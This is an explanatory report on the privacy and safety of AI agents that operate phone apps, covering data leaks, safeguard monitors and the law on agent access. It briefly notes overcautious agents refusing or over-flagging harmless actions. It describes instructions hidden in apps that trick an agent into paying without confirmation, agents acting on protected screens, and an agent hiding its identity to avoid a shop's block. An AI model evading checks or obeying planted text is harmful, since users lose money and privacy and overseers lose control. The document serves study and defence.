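Soon after the Doubao phone went on sale, a video spread in which a user found their bank balance on other devices where they had logged in to Doubao. Sacks reports that other users tried this and found card balances, unpaid bills, digital-currency wallets and investment accounts. The original video has disappeared, but a screen recording remains on the social network Xiaohongshu.

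*Tofu Pocket Mobile Assistant* (2025), whose title mistranslates the name Doubao, reports ByteDance's general statement that it doesn't keep uploaded screenshots after the task. The whitepaper adds that ByteDance doesn't train models on sensitive data. Neither document explains how a balance reached a second device. Doubao may have synchronized the conversation across the user's devices, including an answer or a task record that contained the balance. ByteDance could still have deleted the screenshots in that case, but the balance would have left the phone and been kept after the task.

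The videos are decent evidence that financial details showed up on users' other devices. They don't show that strangers could see the details, that ByteDance's staff looked at them or that the company trained a model on them. Still, it is a problem if a bank balance appears on a tablet the whole family uses, and someone who asked an assistant on their phone to check an account had little reason to expect that.

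### Access that stays on after the taxi arrives

According to Sacks, the Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute tested six phones and found that assistants with accessibility access, which lets them read the screen, could see bank card passwords and chat logs. The institute also found that some phones left this access on after ordering a taxi.

With the access left on, the assistant could have kept reading while the user was looking at something unrelated to the ride, though leaving it on doesn't mean that it did. A flaw in the assistant would also have exposed more. Privacy experts told the institute that phones should notify users before turning the access on and give them a switch to control it, but the institute found the situation in practice "rather chaotic". Sacks doesn't name the phones or say how many left the access on, so the test shows that this happened on phones people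 could buy, but not how common it was.

This is easier to fix than most problems in this field. The phone can detect when the ride request has ended and withdraw the access then, as some of the six already did. Computer Control limits access similarly, because the assistant's permission to operate an app applies within a session.

### Hiding a screen

An Android app can keep a window out of screenshots by setting FLAG_SECURE. Google tells developers that a screenshot of such a window comes out blank, which also helps against fraudsters who persuade people to share their screens. The flag keeps the window off displays that Android classifies as insecure. According to *Android Private Compute Core Architecture* (2022), it excludes the window from processing in the Private Compute Core, an isolated part of Android that handles sensitive data on the phone.

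Whether the flag stops a preloaded assistant depends on how the assistant captures the screen. The ordinary screenshot interface obeys the flag. But the M153's assistant also holds the CAPTURE_SECURE_VIDEO_OUTPUT permission, which lets system software capture protected windows. In videos from December 2025, people accused the assistant of using this permission to read banks' secure keyboards. ByteDance replied that the assistant uses the ordinary interface, obeys the flag and can't capture those keyboards, according to *Tofu Pocket Mobile Assistant*.

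Both accounts could be partly right, since an assistant can hold a permission without using it. If ByteDance is telling the truth, a bank's protected screens are safe from the assistant, but only because ByteDance has chosen to respect the flag.

Google's guide to Computer Control doesn't say how the framework treats protected windows. Signal's developers evidently expect screenshot blocking to work against Gemini. Android code published by e Foundation, which makes its own version of Android, includes a notification for when a protected window appears on a virtual device. An assistant could respond to it by stopping and returning control to the user.

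Hiding a screen doesn't prevent an agent from acting on it. *Secure-screen bypass*, from the documentation for the app-testing tool webmate, explains that automated tests can usually continue on a protected screen that a remote tester can't see. An agent might likewise tap where it expects a button to be. If it has accessibility access, it may also be able to read the window's text from the interface tree, because the flag that hides the screen applies to images.

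The flag can therefore hide a bank balance without stopping a transfer. It could also make a mistaken transfer more likely, because the agent can't check an amount it can't see. An agent that gets a blank screenshot should hand control to the user.

### One company, many apps

A pharmacy's app has a record of a prescription, a calendar lists an appointment, and a banking app shows a payment to a clinic. Someone who sees all three can guess much more about the user's health than someone who sees only one. An agent that works in all three apps may send this information to one company.

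Chen Tianhao of Tsinghua University, whom Sacks quotes, thinks users don't realize that, in return for convenience, they are letting a single agent collect information that used to be scattered across apps.

*PriMobiBench* tested how much a model could learn from such a collection. The researchers invented 50 people, each with 25 private attributes in areas such as health, finances and habits, and edited clues to these attributes into screenshots of agents working in 16 apps. The clues could be as minor as an app icon or an item in the status bar. Models extracted the visible private details with up to 82.5% success and inferred profiles with about 70% success.

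These figures show what a company could do with the screenshots, not what any company does. The researchers planted 2,960 private details, so their screenshots may reveal more than a real user's would. But a company that kept a real user's screenshots could accumulate years of them.

One common reply is that the phone can process the data itself. In *Science and Technology Daily*, Wang (2025) quotes Li Ruiyuan, who recommends that phone makers offer on-device agents because cloud agents have to upload data so often. Another common reply is that narrow sessions limit what an agent sees. Google says that Gemini can reach only the apps a user has allowed, and its help page advises against using automation for sensitive tasks.

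Keeping each session narrow helps protect privacy within a single task but does less to prevent profiling across tasks. If a user orders medicine on Monday and books a taxi to a clinic on Tuesday, the same company receives screenshots from both sessions, however narrow each one is. Deleting the screenshots after each task would do more to prevent profiling than limiting each session to six apps.

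Local processing protects users better because the company never gets the pictures, but people who can unlock the phone are still a risk. Doubao's optional Global Memory feature, which is off by default, keeps an encrypted record of the user's activity on the device, and anyone who knows the lock-screen password can read it. Users can exclude particular apps, times and places, but a jealous partner who knows the password might still learn more from this record than from any single app.

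A local agent can also carry information from one app to another. Google warns that Gemini may unexpectedly share a user's data with third parties. For instance, an agent that has read about a colleague's illness might mention it in a note to a florist.

### Masking the screenshot first

If the phone can't run the whole agent, it can still edit the screenshot before uploading it. CAPED first works out what the task requires, then finds the text and images on the screen and masks private items that the task doesn't need. For the beach photo, it would try to leave Bob and the right picture visible and cover other private items.

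Shen and colleagues planted private details in 28 tasks and scored how much of this information someone could infer from the screenshots of successful runs. The score was 0.766 with no protection and 0.268 with CAPED. Anonymizing just the text lowered it only to 0.752, because faces, photos and other visual clues remained.

The masking also made the agent less capable. On AndroidWorld's 116 ordinary tasks, the agent GUI-Owl-7B completed 77 without CAPED and 64 with it. The prototype leaves everything visible on types of screen it doesn't recognize, which preserves the agent's abilities but could expose information in an unfamiliar medical app. *PriMobiBench* tested a similar approach, which reduced successful profiling by up to 58% and lowered performance by about 8%.

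*MaskClaw* (2026) adds the option of asking the user whether to show or mask something when the software can't determine which to do. This could allow the agent to complete some tasks that would otherwise fail, but users who are asked about every thumbnail will soon stop reading the questions.

Zou and colleagues call masking a "band-aid" and would replace screen reading with structured messages between apps and agents. They are right that an app's declared function can return the price of a pizza without showing the agent the rest of the screen. But most apps don't offer such functions yet, and masking can work without the app's support.

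### People who never agreed

A phone's owner can change the settings, delete the activity or stop using the agent, but a friend whose message appears in a screenshot has none of these options.

Google asks Gemini users to get permission before recording people in a live conversation, and to upload only content they have the rights to. These requests are reasonable when a user deliberately shares something, but impractical when an agent scrolls past twenty people's messages to find one address.

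If Keep activity is on, a reviewer could read one of those messages. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, but this protects the user more than the friend, whose name and photo may be in the image. The reviewed copy can remain for up to three years, even if the user deletes the activity.

Deleting screenshots promptly and masking other people's messages would protect friends without requiring them to do anything. Sacks also describes a proposal in China to require agents to process chat logs and photo albums on the phone. The smaller models that run on phones may handle these tasks less well, but friends' messages would stay off the company's servers.

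## Whether confirmations and checks catch wrong actions

An agent's wrong decision does no harm if something stops it before it takes effect. Gemini lets the user stop or take over a task, and it has several other safeguards. Singh had to give Gemini permission for each app separately, and to review the checkout page and pay at the end. Google says Gemini may also show the user a plan to confirm before it starts.

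These safeguards catch different mistakes. The permission can keep Gemini out of an app but doesn't limit what it does inside one. Users can tell from the plan that Gemini has picked the wrong pizzeria, if the plan names it, but the plan comes too early to show a wrong tap. They can see the effect of a wrong tap on the checkout page only if it changed the order.

### What the stop before payment leaves open

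Google promised that users would have to confirm anything Gemini buys for them, according to Engadget's *Gemini Intelligence brings app automation to Android*. This is probably the most useful of the safeguards, because the user can see the order before paying. If Gemini has put three margherita pizzas in the basket instead of two, the checkout page lists three, and the user can correct the number at no cost.

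Google's help page qualifies the promise, warning that instructions hidden in an app could trick Gemini into placing an order without the user's confirmation. The page doesn't report that this has happened, but the warning suggests that whether Gemini stops for confirmation depends at least partly on the model detecting that it has reached a payment. Many delivery apps keep the customer's card on file, so one tap on "place order" can spend money without a password or a fingerprint.

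Google promises less for messages and changes of address, where Gemini only "aims to" ask first. Refusing to pay doesn't undo such changes or restore an item the agent removed from the basket. An agent can also take actions that never reach a payment screen, such as cancelling a booking, deleting a saved address or starting a free trial that will cost money next month.

The stop button could help, but only if somebody is watching. Singh watched Gemini closely and compared it to an infant taking its first steps. Few people will watch as closely once an agent has ordered their coffee dozens of times. Google's separate web-browsing agent can also run tasks on a schedule, and *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* warns that a user who is offline at the time may be unable to stop one.

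### Which actions deserve a question

If an agent can't ask the user to confirm every action, its designers have to decide which actions matter enough to ask about. In *From Interaction to Impact*, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024) at Apple and the University of Washington worked out a way to rank them. Twelve experts helped list 10 features of an action, such as its effect on the user, its effect on other people, and whether the user can reverse it.

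Whether an action can be reversed can depend on timing. Some messaging apps let the sender retract a message for two minutes. A customer can cancel an order before the shop ships it but has to send the goods back afterwards. Even a successful reversal can leave something behind, such as a notification the other person has already seen. An agent that treats "send" as reversible because the app has an "unsend" button would therefore often be wrong.

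Some effects also take a while to show. One of the experts accidentally changed the difficulty level in a language-learning app and didn't notice straight away, though the change affected how well the lessons worked. If a phone app fails to turn off a garden's watering system, the owner may find out only from the water bill. A confirmation screen wouldn't help much in either case, because the problem isn't visible when the user would have to approve the action.

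The team then had 15 people record actions in common apps that they would be uncomfortable leaving to an AI. Trained annotators sorted the usable recordings into three levels:

- minimal impact, where the agent can go ahead (26.8%)
- moderate impact, where the user wants to confirm or see a summary first (49.3%)
- significant impact, such as permanently deleting an account, where the user wants to do it personally (23.9%)

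Pairs of annotators chose the same level 95.0% of the time but agreed on how reversible an action was only 55.5% of the time. People seem to know when they would want to be asked, even though they often disagree about reversibility, which is one of the main reasons for asking.

The AI models did much worse. The best result was 58.37%, from a version of GPT-4 given the screenshots, the list of features and some worked examples. Answering "moderate" every time would have scored 49.3%. These models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better. The models tested often rated harmless actions as serious. For example, GPT-4 rated clearing a calculator's history as having a significant impact, although the history was empty.

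Gemini may have a mild form of the same problem. Google says one possible mistake is that Gemini asks the user to take over a step it can normally do itself. That is much better than buying the wrong thing, but unnecessary questions also have a downside.

### Fifty-nine alarms, nine of them real

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A detector checks each action first and asks the user about any that look dangerous. It catches 90% of the harmful actions but also flags 5% of the harmless ones:

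harmful actions flagged = 0.90 × 10 = 9

harmless actions flagged = 0.05 × 990 ≈ 50

The user gets about 59 alarms, and only 9 of them, or 15%, are real. Harmless actions are so much more common than harmful ones that even a detector with a small error rate on them produces far more false alarms than real ones. At 20 actions per task, the user would get slightly more than one alarm per task.

Someone who always pressed "allow" would be right about 85% of the time. After a few dozen false alarms, a user could easily stop reading the prompts and approve the nine harmful actions too.

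Making the detector more sensitive barely helps. If it caught all 10 harmful actions, the user would still get about 60 alarms, with only 10 of them real. If it instead flagged 0.5% of the harmless actions rather than 5%, there would be about 14 alarms, and 9 of them would be real. For a detector that asks the user about flagged actions, avoiding false alarms may therefore matter more than catching the last harmful action.

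The arithmetic can't show whether people really stop reading confirmations. Wang Yuan's warning about too many pop-ups is plausible but isn't a measurement. The detector studies below count only what the software flags, not what a person then does.

Researchers could test fairly easily whether confirmations catch wrong actions. They could have volunteers order dinner through an agent for a month, occasionally put a wrong quantity in the basket, and count how many people pay for it. The companies behind these agents may already record how often users refuse a confirmation request and how long they look at it before answering. If nearly everyone approves within a second, they probably aren't reading. I expect the confirmation before payment to work better than most prompts, since it appears only once per order and people are used to checking a bill.

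Letting the agent answer a confirmation prompt for the user does not solve the problem of wrong actions, because published work shows that confirmation can fail when the agent is misled about what it is confirming.

### A second model that watches

*MobileSafetyBench* (2024), an early attempt to test agent safety on phones, ran agents on emulated Android phones with apps for tasks such as social media and banking. It scored agents on helpfulness as well as safety, which is sensible because an agent could avoid wrong actions by refusing every request. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the benchmark has 250 tasks, including 50 with instructions planted by a third party, against which even the best agents were weak.

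Each task in the benchmark came with its own program that checked the phone for harm. This works in a test, where the researchers know the task in advance, but no such program exists for an everyday request like ordering dinner. *OS-Sentinel* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted these programs into a general detector, which was right 54.5% of the time on a set of runs where random guessing would have scored 50%.

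OS-Sentinel combines a rule checker with an AI model and raises an alarm if either finds a problem. The rule checker compares a digital fingerprint of the phone's file information from one step to the next, and searches the screen for sensitive words and patterns such as card numbers. The AI model checks the screenshots and the agent's actions.

The model is meant to catch problems that depend on context. In one example, the user asks the agent to share today's schedule with a group, and the schedule includes a visit to a psychiatry clinic. The user asked for this, and no file has changed suspiciously, but most people would want a warning before the group learned about the appointment.

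Sun and colleagues tested OS-Sentinel on 102 unsafe and 102 safe recorded runs. Half of the safe runs were corrected copies of unsafe ones, so a detector couldn't do well just by recognizing risky kinds of tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model, OS-Sentinel classified 71.7% of the runs correctly, compared with 60.2% for the model alone. The other published scores imply that OS-Sentinel caught roughly three-quarters of the unsafe runs and wrongly flagged about a third of the safe ones. The model alone wrongly flagged a similar share of safe runs but caught only about half of the unsafe ones, so the simple rules contributed a lot.

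Those results are for judging a whole run, but a safeguard has to act before the harmful tap. If a check flags a message only after it has been sent, the user can apologize but can't stop it. Sun and colleagues also scored how closely each method identified the first unsafe step. A method got full marks for the exact step and lost marks for each step it was early or late. The best score was 31.4 out of 100.

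### Setting a budget for harm

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each action before the agent takes it. A model called the Guardian gives the proposed action a risk score between 0 and 1, and the action goes ahead if the score is low enough. Otherwise a second model, the Diagnostician, decides whether to ask the user, make the agent think again or abandon the task. Both models work from a fixed copy of the user's request, so that text on the screen can't replace it.

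The unusual part is how CORA decides what counts as low enough. The user chooses a budget for harm, α. The developers take *n* actions that they have already labelled as harmful or harmless, and choose the highest threshold for which

(H + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

In one experiment, Feng and colleagues used 1,075 labelled actions and set a 5% limit on the expected rate of harm. To meet that limit, at most 52 harmful actions in the labelled set could have gone ahead. The limit then holds for future actions if they resemble the labelled ones.

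CORA's guarantee is weaker than the paper describes. The paper says that with a 1% budget, on average, no more than 1% of the actions the agent takes by itself are harmful. But the formula counts harmful actions as a share of all the actions the agent proposes, including the ones CORA stops. In the example with 10 harmful actions in 1,000, a 1% budget would let nine of them through. The user would have to set the budget at about 0.1% to stop all ten.

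The formula also counts every harmful action equally, whether it exposes a phone number or empties a bank account. Apps change often, so later actions may not resemble the labelled ones. Feng and colleagues partly address this by giving more weight to examples that resemble the user's own apps and phone, but someone still has to collect those examples.

On 150 tasks designed to tempt an agent into harm, CORA had a harm rate of 4.37%, slightly worse than the 3.58% of AutoGLM, the agent it was protecting, without a guard. CORA was much better at intervening correctly, handling 79.8% of the tasks as it should have, compared with 44.4% for unguarded AutoGLM. GPT-5 had a harm rate of only 0.40% but handled just 37.5% of the tasks correctly, which the researchers attribute to excessive caution or giving up early. They are right that an agent can easily get a low harm rate by doing nothing, but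 a user who installs a guard presumably expects less harm, which CORA didn't deliver on this test.

CORA's false alarm rate depended heavily on the test. On 150 ordinary tasks from the same team, it intervened unnecessarily 0.42% of the time. At that rate, most of its alarms in the 1,000-action example would be real if it also caught nearly all the harm. On recorded runs from *OS-Sentinel*, it wrongly flagged 53.92% of the safe runs. Many of these were close copies of unsafe runs, which made them much harder to judge, and a whole run is more likely to be flagged than a single step. Normal phone use is probably closer to the first test, but the false alarms would then cluster around payments and private messages, where the user most needs to take an alarm seriously.

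### Rules checked before a tap

VeriSafe Agent, from Lee, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification*, uses a model only once, at the start. The model translates the user's request into rules, and ordinary software then checks the agent's actions against them. For two margheritas from a restaurant called Roma, a simplified rule might be:

restaurant = "Roma" AND dish = "margherita" AND quantity = 2 → place order

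If the agent tries to place the order with a quantity of one instead of two, the software blocks the tap and reports which condition is unmet. At earlier steps it only warns the agent, because the quantity has to be one before it can be two. The agent can then proceed by choosing the same action again.

A rule about the quantity gives the same answer every time, which is a big advantage over asking a second model about every tap. Lee and colleagues saw a reviewing model flag an action and then approve it when the agent repeated it. On complicated tasks, a model that reviewed actions beforehand also raised false alarms in 60% of the correct runs.

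Researchers tested VeriSafe Agent, which checks whether an agent's actions match the user's instruction, on 300 instructions for 18 popular apps. In half, the agent's path through the app matched the instruction. In the other half, they had changed a detail of the instruction so that the path was wrong. The better of two versions judged 98.33% correctly, which works out to one wrong path missed and four correct paths flagged as wrong.

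VeriSafe Agent's feedback also helped the agent complete tasks. On 25 difficult tasks, an agent based on GPT-4o completed 10 on its own. It completed 13 of the other 15 when given VeriSafe Agent's explanations, but none of them when given comments from a reviewing model.

The table compares the three systems. Its last column assumes that a user gives the agent 20 tasks, of which one goes wrong.

| System | Test | Bad runs caught | Good runs flagged | False alarms in 20 tasks |
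|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Sentinel with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 204 recorded runs | about 76% | about 33% | about 6 |
| CORA | 204 recorded runs | 76.5% | 53.9% | about 10 |
| VeriSafe Agent, better version | 300 instructions | 99.3% | 2.7% | about 0.5 |

VeriSafe Agent leads partly because its test was easier. The errors in that test were clear mismatches, such as looking for top-selling books when the user wanted new releases. The more accurate version also started with a list of conditions known to be relevant to each instruction. Without that list, accuracy was still high, at 94.3%.

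The larger obstacle is that the rules need information from the app. The app's developer has to define things such as "restaurant" and "quantity" and pass on their values before a button takes effect. Lee and colleagues estimate that this takes 5 to 10 lines of code per definition. They couldn't change the 18 commercial apps, so they labelled the screens by hand. Companies that refuse agents have no reason to do this work.

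Some mistakes would also get past the rules. The software enforces a misread request as strictly as a correctly read one. The agent itself marks which of its actions are critical enough for the strict check, so an agent that doesn't realize it is about to place an order may get only a warning. The method is best at checking what the user asked for and helps much less with things the user never mentioned. For example, a rule about dinner has no condition about marketing messages, so signing up for them probably wouldn't break it.

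Even so, checking a few exact values before an irreversible step seems the most promising of these approaches. It rarely interrupts the user, and it can be combined with a stop before payment. A checkout page that highlighted "you asked for two, the basket has one" would be much easier to check than one that only listed the dishes.

### Records of what the agent bought

Some wrong actions will get through, and the user then needs to find them. Google began to offer a record of purchases in November 2026, when *Google Wallet is now available on iOS in the U.S.* (Linarducci, 2026) announced the Wallet app for American iPhones. *Google Wallet adds Agents for Gemini purchases, starting with US profiles* (Rao and AssembleDebug, 2026) describes a new page called Agents, which lists what the user has bought through Gemini and collects receipts, order confirmations and delivery updates.

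The page requires a US payment profile. iPhone owners can open it in the Wallet app, but Android users have to use the Wallet website. This is odd, since Gemini taps through apps only on Android. Rao and AssembleDebug expect the Android app to get the page too, though Google hasn't given a date.

A list like this can help users catch a duplicate order or a purchase the agent made and never mentioned. Gemini is supposed to fill the basket and leave the user to pay, and it is less clear whether the list includes orders made that way, such as a pizza the user paid for in the delivery app.

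The user also has to remember to check the page called Agents. A separate Google Pay feature buys an item when its price falls to a target the user has set. The user reviews the purchase first, and Google and the shop each send an email afterwards. It would make sense to send an email for every purchase that involves Gemini, because it would reach people who would never think to open the Agents page.

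A user who finds a mistaken purchase still has to get it refunded. When customers use Google Pay to buy from another company, Google sends them to the seller for a refund. A shop may take back a kettle, but a restaurant has little reason to refund a meal it cooked as ordered.

The record also covers only purchases, so a user who wants to know whether Gemini messaged a driver, changed an address or accepted marketing emails has to search each app. The user needs a list of changes, like the before-and-after comparison in MobileGym. A list of the agent's taps wouldn't help much.

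Android can't produce a list of an agent's changes by itself, because many of them happen on the app company's servers. The app could supply the list, for example by showing that an agent changed the default address at 6:40 p.m. and offering a button to change it back. The app couldn't take back a message, but the user would at least know that the agent had sent one.

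## What the law says about consent and mistaken orders

Suppose an online shop has told an AI company to keep its agent away, but a customer uses the agent there anyway, and it orders ten kettles instead of one. This raises the questions of whether the agent was allowed to use the shop at all and who pays for the nine extra kettles. The two are largely separate, because a shop's permission doesn't determine whether an agent gets an order right. Courts and regulators have started to address access. For mistaken orders, customers and shops mostly have to rely on rules written for much simpler software.

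### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading case on entry, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, is about Comet, a web browser that the AI company Perplexity released in 2025. Comet runs on the user's own computer, like Chrome, and has an optional agent called the Assistant. According to Judge Milan Smith (2026), the Assistant shops by taking screenshots of the page, sending them to Perplexity's servers and getting back instructions for the next step. Many phone agents work in much the same way.

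Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that Perplexity's AI products couldn't enter its store, and repeated this afterwards. Perplexity chose not to identify the Assistant in the user-agent string, a line of text that websites use to identify visiting software. This identification would have let Amazon recognize and block the agent. Amazon sued in November 2025, complaining of a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick", as Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reports. Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats bullying.

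Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization, or exceeded its authorization, and obtained information that way. It also had to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, toward which it counted the hours its staff had spent on tools to detect and block Comet.

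On March 9, 2026, the district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the case is decided (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). The judge found that the Assistant probably entered customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's, and that Amazon's permission was also necessary. This came close to requiring dual authorization under an American hacking statute. But the appeal courts put the order on hold, so it never took effect (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026).

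The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, threw out the injunction on August 4. The decision depended on the meaning of "accessed". Earlier rulings define access as entering a computer system, and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly; the user's browser did. Smith also reasoned that the law punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person or a company, and that the Assistant is a tool, so the user accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help.

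The court therefore did not decide whether Amazon's permission was necessary, because that question arises only if Perplexity has accessed something. The description of the agent as a tool gives some support to the view that the user's permission is enough, but the ruling doesn't adopt that view.

In 2016, however, the same court held the company Power Ventures liable for sending messages through Facebook users' accounts after Facebook had told it to stop, even though the users had agreed. Smith declined to apply that ruling partly because the court had simply assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers. The 2016 ruling still stands, so a company whose own servers log in to a shop after receiving a warning letter faces more legal risk than Perplexity did.

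Two further points weighed against Amazon. The hacking law is mainly a criminal statute, so on Amazon's reading, a customer who asked the Assistant to buy a kettle might have been an accomplice to a federal crime. Amazon's evidence of harm was also weak. Its witnesses thought the Assistant might not pick the best price or delivery option, and the only shopping-site example its security expert gave did not involve Amazon. Actual counts of mistaken orders or stolen accounts would have been much more persuasive.

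Kieran McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) calls the district court's decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the law to agents. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to review the case, arguing that the three-judge panel had applied the wrong standard, according to Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review Of Agentic AI Injunction* (2026). The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

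### What Amazon can still do

The ruling doesn't require Amazon to allow agents, and Smith noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Smith decided only what "access" means on the facts presented, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs) for what the Assistant does.

On September 20, Amazon blocked Meta's new assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a message saying that an unauthorized agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon also filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Constantin (2026) notes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that both moves rest on contract law rather than hacking law.

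Contract law shifts the risk toward the customer, who agreed to Amazon's conditions and breaks them by sending an agent. Amazon could respond by closing the customer's account. The agent's maker may not have agreed to any conditions. Amazon might argue that the maker persuaded customers to break their contracts, but it would have to prove that as a separate claim.

Amazon says agents should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. It compares them to food delivery apps, which work with the restaurants they take orders for. Perplexity compares its Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at the checkout. Neither comparison fits well. A delivery app has its own customers and takes the orders itself, whereas the Assistant uses the customer's existing Amazon account. Safari, unlike the Assistant, never chooses which product to buy.

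The demand for openness seems reasonable, even if the veto doesn't, because a shop that knows an agent is placing an order can at least treat a strange one with more care. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use passwords without seeing them.

The dispute about access may not be over either. Amazon now accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The ruling depends heavily on how Comet communicates with Amazon, so Amazon may get a different outcome if it can show that the court got this wrong.

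### From a browser to a phone

Much of the court's reasoning also applies to phones. When an agent orders through a shop's app, the app on the customer's phone contacts the shop's servers, just as the customer's browser contacted Amazon's. If the agent's maker only receives screenshots and sends back taps, its position is much like Perplexity's.

The comparison is weaker for some designs. The court didn't decide whether a company could control an agent so closely that the company itself gains entry. A shop might argue that a company has that much control over a preloaded assistant with system permission to tap in any window. Cooley also singles out agents with more autonomy and agents that contact the other company's servers directly. An agent that runs the shop's app on a rented phone in a data centre would be an example of the latter, because the customer's own device never connects to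 the shop.

A phone app also gives the shop more ways to refuse. Nothing in the ruling forbids the shop from programming its app to check the device and not open, as several Chinese apps did on the Doubao phone.

### The argument over dual authorization in China

Chinese lawyers are debating the same issue under different laws. Most at the Fudan seminar opposed dual authorization for everyday tasks. 宁 reports that Zhai Wei of East China University of Political Science and Law based his opposition on the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law, which gives people a right to have their data transferred between companies. Zhai argued that if users can move their data between apps, they can tell an agent to do it for them.

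The right to data portability lets a person ask a company to transfer their data, under conditions the regulator sets. It doesn't obviously let them use software to fetch the data themselves, and it has little to do with buying things.

Zhai's competition argument is stronger. A dominant platform that refuses outside agents without good reason may be abusing its position under the Anti-Monopoly Law. The refusal might also violate the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which bans maliciously making a service incompatible with someone else's. However, the lawyer Jiang Guoqiang pointed out that dominance is hard to prove in China. A company with a real security reason could also presumably argue that its refusal isn't malicious.

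App companies can cite Chinese rulings about data. In 2016 a Beijing court ruled against Maimai, a networking app that had taken users' data from the social network Weibo. The court required the user and Weibo to consent to Weibo sharing the data, and the user to consent to Maimai using it. Dual authorization applies a similar idea to agents. Both sides can also cite the Anti-Unfair Competition Law. As revised in 2025, it also forbids companies from getting around technical protections to obtain data that another company lawfully holds.

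The data cases fit some agents better than others. An agent that copies thousands of prices for its maker looks a lot like Maimai, while one that places a single order for the account's owner doesn't. Chi Cheng warned the seminar against applying the old rulings mechanically, saying courts shouldn't assume that every workaround is illegal or that whatever a user wants is legitimate. Chi wants them to weigh the benefit to users, whether gentler technical methods are available, and the effect on competition. This is sensible, but it doesn't help a developer much in predicting who would win.

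Speakers at the seminar largely agreed that payments and other sensitive financial tasks could require an extra check. They also largely agreed that criminal law should be reserved for serious cases, such as evading risk controls or stealing protected data on a large scale, and kept out of ordinary disputes between companies. The Ninth Circuit was similarly concerned about turning customers into criminals.

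No official rule settles whether an app must accept a phone's AI agent. Soon after the first Doubao phone came out, industry contacts told Sacks in Beijing that regulators wanted to watch it in use before deciding how to intervene. On September 1, 2026, the industry ministry licensed the NaviX Ultra to connect to networks, but the licence doesn't cover whether Taobao must accept the phone's agent. The standard that keeps agents out of banking apps without the bank's consent comes from a group of companies, and ByteDance's procedure, under which 151 apps refused access, is company policy, so neither is law.

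### Europe opens Google's route to rivals

The EU's Digital Markets Act, a law for very large platforms, requires Google to give other developers the same access to Android's features that its own services have. On July 16, 2026, the European Commission specified what this means for 11 features that AI assistants use. One is screen automation through Computer Control, which the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026) describes as currently reserved for Google's services.

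Google has to open Computer Control to rival assistants in Android 18, and no later than August 1, 2027. It can't charge for access or require an assistant to be the phone's default. The obligation also covers Android phones from other manufacturers. The Play store bars independent agents from using accessibility services to plan their own actions, but they would then have an official way to operate other apps in Europe.

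Google may require rival agents to be certified before they can use five sensitive features, including screen automation and declared functions. It has to publish draft conditions by February 1, 2027, accept applications from May 1, and ensure that each assessment is finished within four weeks. This is roughly the right compromise given Google's security argument, since certification tests an agent for safety regardless of who preloaded it.

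Google has a large part in running the test, which is a weakness. The Commission describes certification by independent third parties alongside Google, but Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) points out that Google approves those certifiers and can revoke a certificate. Google can also temporarily suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could seriously harm users. Certified assistants must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which is hard to check from outside. In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission refused to let a platform choose which rivals benefit.

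Some discretion seems unavoidable, because an assistant that obeys text planted by an attacker can do damage, and someone has to be able to stop it quickly. But the company that decides when to do so also sells its own assistant, Gemini. A published test, such as a maximum attack success rate on a standard set of tasks, would make that discretion harder to abuse.

According to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), the decision is binding, but it carries no fine by itself and Google can challenge it in court. It doesn't settle whether a shop can refuse agents. The Commission explains that both the app and the user choose which tasks to offer through declared functions, but for screen automation it mentions only the user's consent. A delivery company that doesn't want agents using its app may therefore have to deal with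 more of them, with no clear way to refuse.

European law can sometimes apply to the app companies too. According to 宁, Mei Zhen told the Fudan seminar that the European Commission had ordered Meta to let rival assistants back into WhatsApp after Meta had allowed only its own. Such an order helps rival assistants only when the app company is as powerful as Meta.

### Ten kettles instead of one

Suppose the agent has access to an online shop, lawfully or not. The user asked for one kettle at $30, but the agent ordered ten, and the shop has charged $300.

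Nearly every American state has adopted the 1999 Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. It defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic messages without a person reviewing each step. A GUI agent and a shop's checkout software both seem to qualify. Two such programs can form a contract even if no person looked at the terms. Under the official comments, the program is a tool, and whoever uses it is generally responsible for the results. The drafters foresaw programs that learn and act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition.

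So there is probably a contract for ten kettles. The Act has an exception for errors, but it doesn't suit this case well. It lets an individual cancel the effect of a mistake made while dealing with another party's electronic agent, if that agent gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must also report the mistake promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have used them.

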